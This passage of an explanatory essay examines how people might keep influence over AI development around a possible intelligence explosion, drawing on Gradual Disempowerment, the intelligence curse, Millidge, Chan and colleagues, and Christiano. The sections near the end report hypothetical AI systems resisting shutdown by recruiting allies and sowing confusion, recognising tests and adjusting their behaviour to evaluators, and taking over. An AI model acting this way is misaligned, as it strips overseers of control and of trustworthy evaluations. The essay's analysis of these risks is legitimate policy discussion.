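Even a capable agent might struggle to earn more than its running costs. If anyone could rent the same model, rivals would offer the same work for less until the price was close to the cost of computing. To expand, the agent would need a surplus. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 for each H100's worth of computing. At that price, an agent that saved $1,000 a year for each H100's worth it used would need 32 years to double its hardware, and its original chips would have failed by then. If it saved $16,000 a year, it would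 need two years. To earn that much, the agent would have to be better than its competitors or own something they needed. While chips and power remained scarce, their owners would probably get most of the profit from the agent's work.

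## What people could still influence in each case

In 2026, investors could hold AI development back by refusing to fund a laboratory, customers by cancelling their subscriptions, and officials by denying a data centre its permit. Some of these methods would stop working after a singularity. Which ones lasted would depend on what AI systems still relied on people for and on whether anyone could enforce a decision against those systems.

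### Seven means of influence

All seven means of influence in this table worked to some degree in 2026. The columns show which would still work after a singularity, according to each of the four views.

| Means of influence | Progress detaches from the economy | Progress still needs capital and customers | Machines go on competing | Whoever is in control decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, or refusing to | Hardly | Yes | Less and less | Only if the ruler needs money |
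| Buying, or refusing to | Hardly | Yes, if the customers are people | Less and less | Only if the ruler allows a market |
| Working, or striking | Until robots do the physical work | Until robots do the physical work | Until robots do the physical work | Until machines replace workers and soldiers |
| Owning shares | While courts and software obey owners | Yes | Less and less | Only if the ruler respects property |
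| Making law and granting permits | While governments can enforce it | Yes | Less and less | Only for the ruler |
| Controlling chips and power | Yes | Yes | Until machines have their own supply | Only for the ruler |
| Setting systems' goals in advance | If alignment works | If alignment works | If competition doesn't change the goals | If alignment works |

People have strong influence over AI development by refusing to invest while laboratories depend on outside money. But an owner who already had enough computers could continue research for a few years without investors. If machines kept competing, their companies would reinvest their own profits and need people's savings less each year. A ruler who could tax people or seize their property might not need investors at all.

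Customers would lose influence in much the same way. A boycott hurts a company that sells to people or to businesses that serve them, but it wouldn't affect an owner who wanted better AI for private use, or a mining company that sold only to robot makers.

AI researchers would lose the power to strike before most other workers, because machines would be doing their jobs. Electricians, miners and chip technicians would keep it as long as the hardware depended on them. Soldiers and officials would matter most under a single ruler, who would have no power if they all refused orders.

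Shareholders can tell a company to slow down even if it no longer needs their money. This works only if courts uphold their rights and the company's software obeys its board. Most people own few shares or none, so few have ever had much influence of this kind.

A government could restrict AI research that no longer depended on markets, because the computers would still be on its territory. Competing machine companies could move to countries with looser rules, as they do in Critch's story. Under a singleton, people would have a lot of influence over the law if it were a democratic world republic and none if it were a dictatorship.

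Chips and electricity give people the most direct control, because no AI system can run without them. But only a few companies and governments have this control, and they would lose it if machines could build and defend their own supply of both, or if copies of a model were running on computers that nobody knew about.

People can use most of these means only while they still have them, but the goals they choose before a singularity could guide AI systems long afterwards. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander wonders whether AI companies' written rules tell their systems to obey the company or the government when the two disagree. He thought a polite letter from the White House could easily settle this at the time, and that the answer might have enormous consequences later.

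### Why institutions serve people

People also influence the economy without trying to. A café opens because people have money to spend on coffee, and they have money mostly because employers need their work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish this implicit influence from explicit kinds such as votes, strikes and boycotts, and they think the implicit kind matters more. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century.

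"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them, so people would lose influence as that need declined. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities and without any AI system that wanted power. Companies would replace workers with AI because their rivals were doing so. People would then earn a smaller share of income and buy a smaller share of what the economy produced, so companies would have less reason to make what people wanted.

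Governments would collect more of their taxes from AI companies and less from workers, so they would gain less from educating people. They would also have less to fear from the public. Human police officers and soldiers can refuse orders and come from the population they are supposed to control, whereas machines that replaced them would have no ties to that population.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if voters used the state to protect themselves from the market, they could then lose influence over the state. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government more than ever, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. The companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying for looser rules.

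Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from the more severe absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy grows a hundredfold while the share that serves people falls from 100% to 5%. People would have five times as much as before, and many might not notice that they had no say over the rest. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

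The argument fits best with the view that machines would go on competing, since any company or country that accepts extra costs to keep people involved is at a disadvantage. A singleton would have no competitors, so it could keep people involved without falling behind, though it would not have to.

### The comparison with oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by comparing AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue don't need to tax their citizens much, and many neglect schools, courts and small businesses, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine predict an "intelligence curse", in which states and companies that earn their money from AI have little reason to invest in people. They think it could be worse than the resource curse, because oil eventually runs out and people have to extract it, whereas AI would keep improving and could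 replace workers, officials and soldiers.

In their account, a few powerful people would probably stay in control for a while and stop needing everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think even the powerful could lose control, because AI systems would make decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise.

But oil states vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway did well because it was already a stable democracy with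 an honest civil service when it discovered oil.

Oman and Norway show that a country can look after its people even when most of its money comes from elsewhere. But neither example is entirely reassuring. Oman's government had reason to fear a revolt, and AI surveillance and weapons would make revolts much easier to prevent. Norway had good institutions before the money arrived, which suggests that countries would need to strengthen theirs before AI companies became the main source of revenue.

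The analogy also has a weakness, because a rival can make an AI model obsolete by building a better one but can't do the same to an oil field. AI companies have to keep spending to stay ahead, and competition might pass most of the gains on to customers as lower prices. Lower prices would benefit people only if they still had some money.

Not all economists consider this kind of future likely. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines a world in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions, but calls it a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very serious effects.

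### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that would speed up the decline but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, political movements and open conflict. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares inventing a technology to opening a door, since people still decide whether to go through it.

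Expectations can also change events. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička suggests that expecting a technological singularity could similarly cause a "social singularity", an abrupt change in society, whether or not the technological one happens.

Mass job losses could provoke a backlash. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* criticizes a scenario in which employment falls to 12%, and argues that intense public opposition would be certain, given that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs.

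People would probably resist, but they might not succeed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind countries that didn't. The more a rule cost companies, the harder they would try to get around it. People would have the most leverage while employers and governments still needed them, but the economy might be booming then, so few would see a reason to use it.

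People don't have to be economically useful to have influence. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, partly because retired people vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. If AI put everyone out of work, they would still have votes. But if the government stopped counting those votes, they couldn't halt the economy by going on strike.

### Whether owning capital would be enough

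If people no longer earned wages, they might live off their investments in the machines that had replaced them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that this would keep them in charge. Kulveit and colleagues mention his comparison of these investors to the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats had owned most of the country's capital and controlled its politics, but the fastest growth came from factories and other new businesses, and most of the profits went to their founders.

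Millidge thinks that people would similarly fail to capture all the gains from an AI economy, and that AI systems would accumulate the rest. If people start out owning everything but miss out on 10% of their share of the growth each time the economy doubles, they will own about 60% after ten doublings and 8% after fifty. They will also be about 600 times as rich after the first ten, so they may not feel they are losing anything. Their practical control could disappear sooner, because managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know even more.

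The comparison with the aristocracy overlooks an important difference. Factory owners were people with legal rights and ambitions of their own, whereas an AI system can own property only if the law allows it or nobody manages to stop it. If every AI system worked for a human owner, new companies could still ruin old ones, but people would keep the wealth. Millidge accepts that companies have little direct reason to build AI agents that pursue their own interests. He expects such agents to arise by mistake, because hostile people build them deliberately, or because AI systems are gradually given more freedom to act.

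Another worry is that a singularity would freeze everyone's share of wealth, an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that Alexander discusses. AI would do all the work, including starting companies, so poor people could no longer get rich through talent or effort. Everyone would have equally good AI advisers and earn the same return on their investments, so a person who began a thousand times as rich as a neighbour would always remain so.

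Alexander gives eight reasons for doubt, including the possibility that AI will kill everyone or make property meaningless. He thinks governments would quite likely intervene. Voters tolerate large fortunes partly because they think capitalism needs them, and they might be less generous to immortal billionaires who had nothing left to do. A wealth tax that kept returns below economic growth would eventually make everyone equal.

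Alexander also points out that small savings could grow quickly. If investments grew a thousandfold in the first year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 universal basic income would have $25 million a year later. Over centuries, the biggest wealth gap might be between people who had been saving since the singularity and people born long after it.

The frozen-wealth argument depends on everyone earning the same return, while Millidge expects newcomers to earn the best returns. In either case, people would keep what they owned only if somebody enforced their property rights, and a government strong enough to do that could also tax and redistribute wealth. Over the long run, control of the government would therefore matter more than how much anyone owned.

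### Acting before an explosion begins

The paper by Chan and colleagues mainly urges governments to use their influence early. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, as well as Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Those from AI companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

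They warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close. HotNews' *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* lists their three priorities for governments:

- **Find out what is happening.** Companies should have to report on how they use AI in AI research, and independent auditors should work inside them.
- **Be able to control the pace.** Governments could limit how much AI systems may improve in a given period, and work with data centres so that they could suspend particular research projects.
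- **Prepare for an explosion anyway.** Governments should have emergency plans for the different forms it might take.

InfoCom adds that companies would report what share of their research AI does, how fast they are progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI to make high-stakes research decisions. Such reports would be especially valuable if progress no longer depended on markets. In 2026, outsiders can learn a lot about an AI company from its products, prices and fundraising, but they would learn much less about a laboratory that used its best systems only for its own research.

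People might have little time to influence AI development. According to 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper suggests that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At that speed, if a government took six months to write a new rule, AI would meanwhile make as much progress as it did in five years at the old pace.

This estimate assumes the return to research is well above 1. The paper cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. Chan and colleagues say AI had not yet made researchers productive enough to start an explosion, although newer systems were probably getting close.

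### Why it could be hard to stop later

Christiano explained in his November 2026 Hinton Lectures why governments might not be able to simply switch AI off. He fears a takeover in which he or the American president would have as little chance of stopping AI systems as an ordinary person has of stopping the US military.

An AI system trying to avoid being shut down could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements among people. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports an expert's example of a government that takes drastic action to regain control. Ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the crisis or whether the government or technology companies were abusing their power. Officials would need cooperation from soldiers, engineers and voters, many of whom might be unsure which side to support.

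The warning signs could also be misleading. Christiano says AI systems can recognize when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. A government that waited for a system to fail a test might act too late.

Rivalry makes stopping even harder. Christiano thinks a country or company that gave up AI while others kept using it would face risks of its own, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He particularly worries that the United States might decide further development is unsafe only after an adversary has the technology. It would then have to choose between continuing development it considers dangerous and stopping while its rival continues.

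In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligent system during an intelligence explosion, and the laboratories would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. The risk of theft seems more certain than the risk of AI systems creating political confusion, because theft requires only competent spies and the risk would exist even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

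Christiano concludes that AI companies should probably slow down immediately. He thinks AI might go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in only a few months, which would leave very little time to build institutions that could control it. By slowing down, he means "not training GPT-7" and other larger models while people develop better safeguards, not abandoning AI. The pauses of 2026 showed that companies could stop for weeks, but they did so voluntarily and while their systems still depended on them.

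### Whether slowing down only postpones it

Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that slowing AI down would only delay an intelligence explosion, because if there is a level of capability at which one starts, AI will still reach it eventually. Halving the rate of progress might move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent an explosion. Smith thinks a sufficiently frightened world could manage a slowdown, but he doesn't believe anyone could enforce a halt.

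He also doubts that alignment researchers could use the extra time to make an explosion safe, because humans would fall behind as soon as it began and superintelligent systems would then decide on their own goals. Even without an explosion, he expects ordinary progress to make AI superhuman at most things within relatively few years, so he thinks people focus too much on whether one will happen.

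Smith's argument is strongest if capability alone determines when an explosion starts. But if AI progress still depends on the economy, growth in spending matters too. In the rough calculation based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, progress accelerated only because better AI brought in more money for chips. If that is right, a lasting limit on spending or chips could prevent self-sustaining acceleration rather than just delay it. However, full automation could make the research loop strong enough to sustain acceleration without that extra money.

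A delay could also change who has power when an explosion comes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, wants to slow AI down so that people can distribute power widely and reverse mistakes. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that under his plan, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. People would therefore lose most of their influence as workers even during the slowdown. They would have to strengthen their influence as voters or owners before that happened.

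A badly designed delay could make an explosion faster. If governments restricted research on algorithms for five years but let companies keep buying chips, the companies would have far more computers to run automated researchers and their experiments when the restrictions ended. Limiting chips as well as research would avoid this, but would be harder to agree on because the same chips also run the AI that people already use.
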